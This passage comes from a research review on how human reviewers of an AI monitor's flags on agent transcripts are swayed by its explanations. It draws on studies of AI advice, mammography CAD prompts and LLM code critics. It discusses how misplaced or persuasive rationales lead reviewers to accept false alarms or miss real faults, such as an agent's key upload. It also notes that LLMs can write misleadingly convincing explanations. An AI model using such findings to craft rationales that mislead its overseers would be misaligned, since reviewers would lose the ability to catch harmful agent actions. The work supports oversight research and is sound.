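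The benefit would shrink if the advice were wrong more often. If the estimates are taken at face value, explanations added 4.7 correct decisions for every 100 pieces of right advice and removed 2.3 for every 100 pieces of wrong advice. At those rates, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out if two thirds of the advice were wrong, and explanations would lower accuracy if more than that were wrong. The 2.3 is too uncertain to give an exact break-even point, but explanations could well lower accuracy when a monitor's flags are mostly false alarms.

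Mishra and colleagues also tested a display that resembles several monitors voting on a run. Some participants saw the overall advice alongside the AI's separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was equally accurate whether or not these verdicts agreed, so participants could not use agreement to judge whether the advice was right. The extra verdicts still raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.8% to 74.7%, and lowered the share of wrong advice that they rejected from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = .040). People followed the advice more when they could see that the verdicts agreed, but visible disagreement did not change their decisions. Before showing reviewers matching verdicts from several monitors, a company should find out how often those monitors make the same mistake.

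Written explanations had a larger effect on lay people who judged skin photographs. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma from harmless moles. The AI's advice was correct for 10 of the 12 images each person judged. Correct advice alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points, and correct advice with an explanation from a language model raised it by 13.4. Wrong advice alone lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, and wrong advice with an explanation lowered it by 21.1.

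These explanations tended to apply a real but ambiguous criterion, and they rarely described features that were not in the picture. In one case, the AI had mistaken an irregular but benign mole for melanoma, and the explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. The rationale about the permitted key would be similar, because the agent did read a key, as a thief would.

The experiment also offers some evidence on correct advice given with a poor reason. When the AI was right but dermatologists had rated its explanation as low in quality, people did about 12 points better with text than with a heat map, and about 9 points better than with a set of similar images. Kayser and colleagues found that doctors and students agreed with the AI more often when it gave its reason in a sentence. Reviewers may therefore reject fewer of a monitor's correct flags when a poor explanation is text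 rather than highlighting, but the same readiness to go along with text would lead them to accept more false alarms.

Xu and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 153 primary care physicians named the skin condition in a photograph. Wrong advice changed their accuracy by about 2 percentage points at most, whatever explanation came with it, and the researchers conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without help, which left few right answers for wrong advice to change. Physicians who would have been wrong anyway may still have adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, and the accuracy figures would not show it.

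The timing of the AI's advice also mattered. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. Among physicians with written explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis. The low starting accuracy affects this measure too, since a doctor who found the cases too hard would also count as deferential. But the comparison is relevant to monitoring because a reviewer almost always sees the flag before forming an opinion of the run.

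Toning down the language of AI explanations may not help much. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o explain its predictions in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The 320 participants predicted whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course, and the model was right about 70% of the time. Explanations made people follow the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three styles and a prediction with no explanation (p = .44). This happened even though participants learned after every case whether they had answered correctly. In exploratory analyses, the more persuasive styles may have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

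Screening written proposals is closer to a reviewer's job, because screeners read a document and may be given a reason to reject it. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) describes a field experiment in which 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 proposals for improving health equity. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal. Some screeners saw only the recommendation, some also saw a rationale, and others worked without AI. The rationales made screeners rely on the AI more, and screeners with AI help followed it most readily when it advised rejection. A recommendation to reject is much like a flag, so reviewers may also be prone to accept false alarms. The comparison is limited, however, because whether a proposal deserves to pass is partly a matter of judgment, while a reviewer can establish whether a key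 left the company.

*Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations that researchers had generated to mislead people. The 589 participants rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. The 2024 version of the paper reports that a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and that an explanation from GPT-3 raised it by a further 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Most of the harm therefore came from the verdict itself, so a company that hid its monitor's reasons would remove only part of it.

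Participants who did better on a test of careful thinking were not significantly more resistant to the misleading explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more inclined to believe it after reading the AI's argument that it was true. Danry and colleagues point out that self-rated knowledge may reflect overconfidence, so this does not mean that real expertise is useless.

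A language model can produce a misleading reason without anyone trying to deceive. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), researchers told models to explain incorrect answers, and the explanations made those answers look correct to people and other models. The explanations often reframed the question or mentioned only details that supported the answer. A monitor that reaches a verdict before writing its rationale is likewise explaining a fixed answer, and training it to win reviewers' agreement could make its rationales more misleading.

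AI filters that sort flags before human review may be influenced in the same way. A filter given a fluent rationale might pass on a false alarm that it would have dropped if given only the transcript. A company also could not safely use AI judges to predict which rationales will sway its reviewers, because the correlation between human and AI ratings of individual explanations never exceeded 0.1.

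### The average effect of adding explanations

Meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments, seem to differ on whether explanations help. Mishra and colleagues cite one that found AI assistance improved people's performance, but explanations added nothing beyond the AI's prediction. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked at 420 papers on generative AI and found larger gains from AI help in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = .002).

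The two results can both be true because they measure different things. The first is the effect of adding explanations to a prediction. Vaccaro and colleagues compared people with AI help to people without it, then checked whether the gain was larger in experiments that included explanations. Those experiments may also have used better models or more suitable tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, not causal. The first result is more useful to a company that already has a monitor and is deciding whether to show its reasons.

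Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI help did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Mishra and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their participants were right between 62% and 67% of the time, depending on the display, when helped by an AI that was right 75% of the time. Having a person review a monitor's output therefore doesn't necessarily give better results than using the monitor alone.

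An average effect near zero can also result from opposing effects that cancel out. If explanations make people follow all advice more often, they will improve decisions where the AI is usually right and harm them where it is usually wrong. A pooled estimate of accuracy is therefore of little use for judging a particular monitor unless the monitor's share of false alarms is similar to the share of wrong advice in the experiments.

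### When people notice a bad reason

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help when they make an answer easy to check. To support this, they sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed such a check. It did in five tasks, and in all five, people and AI together outperformed either alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people and AI together also outperformed either alone when people saw just the AI's answer and a confidence score. Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were out, so the pattern is a good reason to take the idea seriously but not an independent test of it.

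They compare a useful explanation to a certificate in computer science, which is evidence that lets someone quickly check the answer to a problem that is slow to solve. For example, someone can quickly follow a highlighted path through a large maze, even if finding that path would take a long search.

Good rationales can make correct flags easy to confirm without making false alarms as easy to rule out. If a rationale points to the upload at step 31, the reviewer can open that step and see that the key was uploaded. But no single step proves a run harmless, so a reviewer who finds the cited step innocent may still have to read the rest of the run.

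Vasconcelos and colleagues directly tested how the effort of checking affects reliance on an AI, in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to pick the correct exit from a maze out of four options, and an AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, its explanation traced a path through a wall. The researchers counted how often people accepted a wrong exit, which is overreliance in the older sense.

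Compared with just naming an exit, highlighting the AI's path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), but not measurably in small and medium ones. The largest mazes were hard to solve alone, but the highlighted path was still fairly easy to follow. When the researchers replaced the highlighting with written directions such as "left, up, right", people accepted more wrong exits and did about as badly as people who had seen no explanation. In an exploratory test, the AI's path turned blue after crossing a wall, and average overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version.

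People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice, because people check when the likely benefit is worth the effort. A long transcript resembles the largest maze, so a rationale that links to an exact step and quotes the relevant command should help a reviewer a good deal. A paragraph that describes the run in general terms is more like the written directions, because the reviewer still has to match it to the transcript. A reviewer who has to clear a fixed number of flags per hour has less reason to check the rationale.

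People can sometimes detect a bad argument without checking any facts. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, misleading explanations for false headlines were 0.35 points less effective on the five-point scale when the verdict did not follow logically from the explanation (p = .02). The difference was not significant for true headlines that the AI called false (p = .13). Mishra and colleagues mention another study in which contradictions within an explanation reduced people's reliance specifically on wrong answers. Reviewers might similarly detect a bad rationale if a monitor describes a deletion as routine but flags it as an attack. They could not detect the error in the rationale about the permitted key this way, because its argument is sound if the reader assumes the agent had no permission. To reject it, the reviewer has to look up the agent's permissions, and a link to them beside the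 flag would make that check quick.

The maze experiments leave out the case of a correct flag with a wrong reason. The AI never suggested the right exit with a path through a wall, so participants could safely treat a bad path as proof of a bad answer. A reviewer who applied that rule to the complaint about step 12 would dismiss a correct flag. Making a monitor's bad reasons easier to spot should help reviewers reject false alarms, but it could also lead them to reject more correct flags unless they keep reading after finding that the reason is wrong.

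## Studies of misplaced marks on medical images

Radiologists used software that marks suspicious regions long before anyone used an AI model to monitor an agent. In breast screening, radiologists and other trained readers examine many mammograms (breast X-rays), fewer than 1% of which show cancer. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* explains that readers miss some cancers because they never look at the right place, and others because they see the abnormality and dismiss it. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software searches a film for suspicious regions and puts a mark, called a prompt, on each one. The reader decides whether the region looks abnormal and whether to recall the woman for more tests.

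CAD sometimes puts its prompts on healthy tissue in a film that shows a cancer elsewhere. This is the closest older parallel to a correct flag that cites the wrong step, because the case does need attention but the mark directs it to the wrong place. The parallel is imperfect because a monitor's flag is a verdict on the whole run, while CAD gives no verdict on the film as a whole. The system in the best-known studies placed about two prompts on the average case, so a prompt was weak evidence of cancer.

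### Marked in the wrong place, or not marked at all

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, distinguished cancers on films that CAD left unmarked from cancers on films that it marked only in the wrong places. An earlier British trial with 50 readers had found that CAD made no significant difference to accuracy, but it included few cancers that CAD had missed. The researchers therefore assembled 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. Of those 30, CAD had marked the cancer correctly in 10, marked nothing in nine, and marked only the wrong places in 11.

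Reader studies like this one use films with known diagnoses because researchers can't count the misses in a trial in ordinary practice. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* points out that a radiologist who overlooks a cancer does not know it, and the miss is discovered only if the cancer shows up later.

Twenty readers judged the 60 cases with CAD prompts. They found so few of the cancers that the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same films without prompts, to see whether the films were simply hard to read. The table gives the share of correct decisions, meaning recall for a cancer and no recall for a normal film.

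| Films | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, with prompts (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, unmarked (18) | 94% | 88% |

The 13-point difference for misplaced marks was statistically significant (p < .01), and a 12-point difference remained significant after the researchers excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on the films. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers had learned to treat the absence of a prompt as a sign that nothing was wrong, and so either searched less carefully or dismissed an abnormality they had seen.

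However, the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the results in the table suggest that the groups differed. Even when the marks were correct, readers with CAD recalled fewer cancers than readers without it. They also recalled fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. Subtracting the 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers from the other two gaps roughly corrects for this, and leaves a loss of about 4 points for misplaced marks and 16 for missing ones. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the 9-point gap was not itself significant and the cancers differed in difficulty. Still, they suggest that the evidence of harm is much stronger for unmarked cancers than for misplaced marks.

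Some readers also did not notice that CAD had become less reliable. It missed two thirds of the 30 cancers in this set, compared with about a third in the earlier trial, in which all 20 readers had taken part. Of the 10 who returned a questionnaire, four thought CAD had missed the same proportion as before, and five found the prompts more useful than before because fewer were distracting. A company should therefore not count on its reviewers to report that a monitor has started citing the wrong steps.

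### Recalls for the wrong reason

Misplaced marks may have seemed less harmful than missing ones because of how the researchers scored the answers. They counted any recall of a woman with cancer as correct, even if the reader had overlooked the cancer and recalled her because of a false prompt.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, measured how often readers recalled a patient with cancer because of something other than the cancer. The researchers call these "false-target recalls". They used paper forms from the earlier trial, on which the 50 readers had drawn the position of every feature that concerned them, and compared these drawings with the places where a radiologist had located the cancers. The main analysis covered 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. About 13.5% of the recalls were false-target recalls.

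The 13.5% figure depends on which cases the analysis includes. The researchers left out 14 obvious cancers that every reader had recalled. If all of those recalls were for the right feature, the share across all the cancers would be about 9%. The researchers also warn that a different rule for deciding whether a reader had found the cancer could raise or lower the figure. Even so, experienced people fairly often reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, with or without help from a machine.

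Many of these correct recalls were partly luck. Each reader saw the same films once with CAD and once without. When a reader made a false-target recall in one session, the same reader made another for the same woman in the other session only about 40% of the time. In about 35% of cases the reader did not recall her, and in the remaining 25% the reader found the cancer. A woman recalled for the wrong feature does get more tests, but the tests begin from a misleading account of what to look for. A security team that investigates the 50-step run because of the deletion at step 12 has a similar disadvantage.

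Readers made 196 false-target recalls with CAD and 196 without, so there is no sign that CAD made them more common overall. But the prompts did affect how readers judged individual areas. A false prompt made readers 4.9 percentage points more likely to call a healthy area suspicious, and a correct one made them 2 to 3 points more likely to call a cancer suspicious. When CAD did not correctly prompt a cancer area, readers were 3.7 points less likely to call it suspicious than when they worked without CAD. Across all cancer areas, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

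Alberdi and colleagues conclude from this that counting recalled cancer cases can be a misleading way to assess CAD. Counting confirmed flags can mislead in the same way when assessing a monitor. Radiology has scoring methods that avoid this problem by giving credit only for marks in the right location.

### Where readers look

A mark in the wrong place can cause a miss at two stages. At the search stage, *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that readers look first at the marked area and then examine the rest less thoroughly. At the decision stage, readers find the abnormality but judge it harmless. One experiment in that paper found signs of this second effect, as participants were more likely to call a cancer benign if CAD had marked the wrong place, but the same laboratory has not seen this in all its experiments. *The message matters* cites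 experiments in which people missed cancers outside the highlighted area more often than they would have without CAD.

Eye tracking gives more direct evidence about search. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI support, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds on the region of the cancer instead of 4.4. Their accuracy also improved, with the chance that a reader would rate a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random healthy one rising from 0.93 to 0.97. The narrower search presumably helped because the AI usually pointed to the right place. The figures combine cases where the AI was right and wrong, so they do not show what happened when it pointed to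 the wrong place.

A 2026 experiment included many more AI errors. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, says the 10 readers worked in the British screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they read 60 cases, first unaided and then, six weeks later, with AI prompts. The AI was right on 32 cases, missed a cancer on 14 and raised a false alarm on 14. On the cancers the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie does not separate films with no prompts from films with prompts in the wrong place.

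The readers' eye movements on those cases changed much less than their decisions. They made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, and the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Such small changes seem unlikely to explain a 32-point drop in sensitivity on their own, so readers may have looked at many of the cancers and judged them harmless. When the AI raised a false alarm, specificity (the share of healthy women the readers did not recall) rose from 21% to 39%. As in the 2004 study, part of the drop in sensitivity could therefore have occurred because readers were more reluctant to recall anyone. Practice could also have contributed, because the AI session always came second.

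Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for the tendency to stop looking after one finding. A reader who spots a broken rib might overlook a small tumour in the same image. A false prompt could have the same effect if the reader accepts the marked area as the abnormality. Satisfaction of search could therefore produce false-target recalls, but none of these experiments isolates it.

People can also miss something visible because their attention is on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths called nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists did not see it.

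Satisfaction of search would affect a reviewer who believes the deletion at step 12 is the fault and so stops before reaching step 31. A reviewer who sees that the deletion was harmless has found no fault and so has no such reason to stop. Inattentional blindness could still cause this reviewer to miss the upload while looking for other deletions.

### Heat maps and boxes

CAD marks a place on an image but doesn't identify what is wrong there. Newer systems often give a diagnosis and mark the evidence for it on the image, much as a monitor raises a flag and cites a step. In principle, a doctor who sees that the marked place makes no sense can discount the diagnosis.

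Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read nine case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. About half saw only the AI's ratings, and the others also saw a heat map of the areas of the chest X-ray that the ratings were based on. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians were right about 73% of the time on their own. A reasonably accurate AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them.

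The researchers also trained some models to be biased, for example to predict pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older. These models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Healthcare Dive reports that heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of that loss, which was not statistically significant. Michigan Engineering describes one case in which some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, even though the heat map highlighted areas outside the lungs.

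Clinicians who overlook a mark in an absurd location when the AI is wrong may well do the same when it is right. But in the chest X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues, correct advice with an inaccurate explanation hurt performance.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists made better use of heat maps. When wrong AI advice came before their own reading, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without heat maps and in 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. This could differ from Jabbour's result because radiologists look at images all day and may recognize at once that a highlighted area cannot explain a diagnosis. The two studies also involved different kinds of AI error.

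A well-placed mark can make correct advice more useful. In 2022, 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was wrong on two. Some physicians saw a box around the region the advice was based on, while others saw a typical image of the disease for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw comparison images. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with comparison images, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians also agreed with the advice more quickly when it came with a box, whether it was right or wrong, so some of the benefit may have come from agreeing more readily rather than checking better. The experiment did not pair a correct diagnosis with a deliberately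 misplaced box.

Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces*, had 10 radiologists read 140 chest X-rays for lung nodules and masses, with the AI's output shown in different ways. Accuracy, on the scale Gommers and colleagues used, was 0.82 without AI, 0.87 with text only, 0.77 with text and a confidence score, and 0.80 when the display also marked the location on the image. Neither of the last two differed significantly from accuracy without AI. Eight of the 10 radiologists preferred the display with the location, although accuracy was higher with text alone.

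The location always appeared with the confidence score, and accuracy was no better with the score and text alone, so these results do not show that marking the location did harm. They also do not show how radiologists reacted to a misplaced mark, because they combine images the AI got right with images it got wrong.

Across studies, the average benefit of explanations is modest. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a heat map was added, but the gain from the heat map was not significant. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* includes 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and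 two found a decline.

A location also lets the reader check only part of the AI's reasoning. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, used interviews to examine three kinds of explanation. One helped radiologists verify individual lesions and catch local errors, but did not let them check how the AI had classified the cancer. A step number has the same limit, because a reviewer cannot tell from it why the step was harmful.

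### How far experience protects

Experienced readers generally resist wrong AI output better than beginners, but the size of the advantage varies widely. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the marks and only 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable in both conditions. Each figure comes from just 30 readings, so a larger study may find that wrong marks affect very experienced readers too.

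In a larger experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were categories of suspicion, not marks, so the experiment doesn't show how experts respond to a misplaced mark.

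Radiologists do not always defer to machines, though. In many screening programmes, two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI with second readers who followed a human. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader corrected it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Second readers also dismissed a small number of the AI's correct warnings. Final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

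### From films to transcripts

A wrong location probably does more harm in a transcript than on a film because of how a transcript is laid out. In the experiment by Gommers and colleagues, unaided radiologists took about 29 seconds per examination and looked closely at only about a ninth of the breast. They could do this because the whole image was in view, and something odd at the edge of their vision could draw their eyes to it. A reviewer reading step 12 of a transcript cannot notice a problem at step 31 in this way.

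Radiologists also learn to search the whole film, and readers in the British studies were told to look at it in the normal way before checking CAD's prompts. A reviewer, by contrast, usually starts from the monitor's flag and may open only the step it cites. A company could have reviewers skim the run before they see the monitor's reason, but the benefit is uncertain. According to AuntMinnieEurope, radiologists in the study by Pesapane and colleagues who had already formed a correct view changed it to match wrong AI advice in 33.9% of readings, almost as often as they followed wrong advice that came first. Skimming would at least take the reviewer past step 31, though it would take up much of the time the monitor was meant to save.

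The finding about unmarked cancers applies to flagged runs, where every step that the monitor does not cite is like an unmarked area of a film. If reviewers learn that the monitor usually cites the right step, they may start to treat the other 49 as safe. The comparison is weaker for unflagged runs, because reviewers may never open them, whereas radiologists in a screening programme read every film, with or without a prompt.

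## Studies of people reviewing code and text with machine critiques

A program or a court file is more like an agent's transcript than a mammogram is, because a person has to read it to find out what is wrong. Researchers have given people such material with a machine's list of alleged faults and counted how many real faults the people reported. Few studies checked whether people understood the faults they reported, so most of the results are only indirect evidence about correct flags with wrong reasons.

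### Critiques of planted faults

Two early OpenAI studies used models that are now old. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticize short summaries of stories and articles. Paid reviewers read a summary and listed every flaw they could find. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

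Reviewers who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws, but they might have adopted false ones. To test this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. The writers judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' critiques valid, compared with 73% for unassisted reviewers. Because assisted reviewers wrote more critiques, the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

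McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied code rather than summaries. They trained a critic from the GPT-4 family, called CriticGPT, and paid contractors to plant subtle bugs for it to find in programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs from being too easy, the contractors also checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

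Graders who could see the description of the bug then rated critiques of the program from 1 to 7 on several questions. The main one was whether the critique pointed out that bug, which the paper calls "critique-bug inclusion". Graders also rated whether the critique missed any severe problem and whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than human contractors, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

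Neither paper distinguishes a false alarm from a critique that flags a real fault but explains it wrongly. If a critique quotes the line with the planted bug but describes some other problem, a grader might mark it as a missed bug, a fake problem or both. The complaint about step 12 would be marked the same way, and the scores would not show that the monitor was right to flag the run.

Both papers do compare detection with attribution in the models themselves. Saunders and colleagues also had their models judge whether a summary contained any flaw at all. The results suggested that the models recognized some flawed summaries without naming the flaw, and larger models did not clearly close this gap. Later tests have measured the same gap on agents' transcripts. McAleese and colleagues found some cases where critics caught a bug that a detector missed. They trained separate models to tell tampered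 code from untampered code, and looked at the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong. The critics still caught the planted bug in about 54% of those cases. A company might therefore catch more bad runs if it used written critiques as a second detector, and not only to explain a score.

### More real faults, more invented ones

A critic that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. To control the balance, they generated 28 candidate critiques of a program and picked the one with the highest value of:

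predicted human rating + length modifier × number of highlighted passages

A higher length modifier favors critiques that comment on more passages. These critiques catch more bugs but also make more false claims, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would help reviewers most. A monitor's developer must similarly choose whether the monitor cites one suspicious step or five. A list of five is more likely to include step 31, but it gives the reviewer more harmless steps to check.

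People can remove some of the false claims in machine critiques. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them, and less often added their own. Their finished critiques contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. Compared with critiques by people working alone, they covered serious problems better but contained more nitpicks and invented bugs.

Critiques did not always improve verdicts, however. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct. Critiques from an early critic did not significantly help them, apparently because the critic could not find the bugs in solutions to such hard problems either.

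*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews of 179 proposed code changes in real software projects with the reviews that people had written. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the points that people had raised. It also raised many points that people had not, and about 40% of these were meaningful. A person who reads only the model's comments would therefore miss most of what another person would have noticed.

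Developers also leave many automated comments unaddressed. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers at one company closed 26.2% of a tool's comments without acting on them. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites research in which 60% to 70% of comments from language models remained unresolved. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), reviewers complained, among other things, of AI comments that were wrong because they did not account for a project's unwritten rules or for code outside the proposed change. A monitor that lacks information about which folders an agent may delete could make the same kind of mistake.

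These counts are only indirect evidence about wrong reasons. A developer may ignore a comment because it is false, because it is trivial, or because it points to a real fault but explains it badly, and the counts don't distinguish these cases.

### Where code reviewers looked

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment on whether an automated review changes which parts of a program people examine. The researchers planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. In a third of the reviews, developers worked alone. In another third, they started from a GPT-4 review, which they could edit or add to. In the rest, they started from a review that named every planted fault. The researchers wrote this review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told developers it was automated.

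Developers given an automated review tended to focus on the places it had marked. Developers who worked alone commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's review and 407 for those who started from the complete one. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in each condition, so developers with an automated review more often commented on the same lines as each other. They also went beyond the marked places, since final reviews that started from GPT-4's contained 11.8 issues on average, about 7.1 from GPT-4 and 4.7 from the developer.

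These additions included few of the planted faults. GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted faults on average, and developers who started from them reported a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked alone. If they had found half of the faults that GPT-4 missed, they would have reached about 71%. The shortfall is large enough to suggest that the automated review partly replaced the developers' own search, although some of it may be because the faults GPT-4 missed were also hard for people to find. GPT-4 missed some serious faults, including a program that used base 8 instead of base 16 to write hexadecimal numbers.

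The experiment had only 24 reviews in each condition, too few to show how much GPT-4's review helped or hurt. The estimated difference from working alone is close to zero, but the margin of error runs from half to double the odds of finding a given fault.

Reviews took 42 minutes on average without help, 56 with GPT-4's review and 57 with the complete review. These differences were not significant, but there is no sign that even a fully correct review saved time, perhaps because developers still had to check each comment against the code. Average confidence was similar, at 3.5, 3.7 and 3.8 out of 5.

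Tufano and colleagues recommend that people inspect the code before reading the automated review, which means giving up the hope of saving time. The order may matter because, as one respondent in the 2024 company study worried, reviewers might assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 106 people in which reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first. Similarly, reviewers of a long transcript may pay less attention to late steps, whatever the monitor cites.

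On average, developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised. The experiment has no category for comments that identify a real fault but explain it wrongly, so it offers only indirect evidence about the effect of wrong reasons. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of newer code-review agents, still cites findings like these as a caution against trusting automated reviews too much.

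### Correct claims with bad descriptions

A more recent experiment does separate a true claim with a bad explanation from a false claim. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition, here about the function's output, and raises an error if the condition is false. Half of the assertions were correct. Most came with a comment describing the assertion in English, which could be exact, too strict, too loose, or both too strict and too loose.

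One function, for example, returned the elements that two lists had in common, sorted and without repeats. The correct assertion checked all of this, but the loose comment didn't mention repeats.

Programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Even exact comments did not make them significantly more accurate. They were less accurate with loose comments than with exact ones (p = .037). They were right 54.3% of the time with loose comments and 62.7% with no comment, but were more confident with loose comments (4.25 against 3.99 on a scale from 0 to 5, p = .005).

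In their abstract, Kaufman and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to "low-quality explanations", but they report a significant loss only for loose comments. They did not correct for multiple comparisons, and a p-value of .037 would not be significant after a standard correction for three kinds of bad comment. The main results pool correct and wrong assertions, so they give no separate figure for correct assertions with bad comments, which would be the closest match to a correct flag with a wrong reason.

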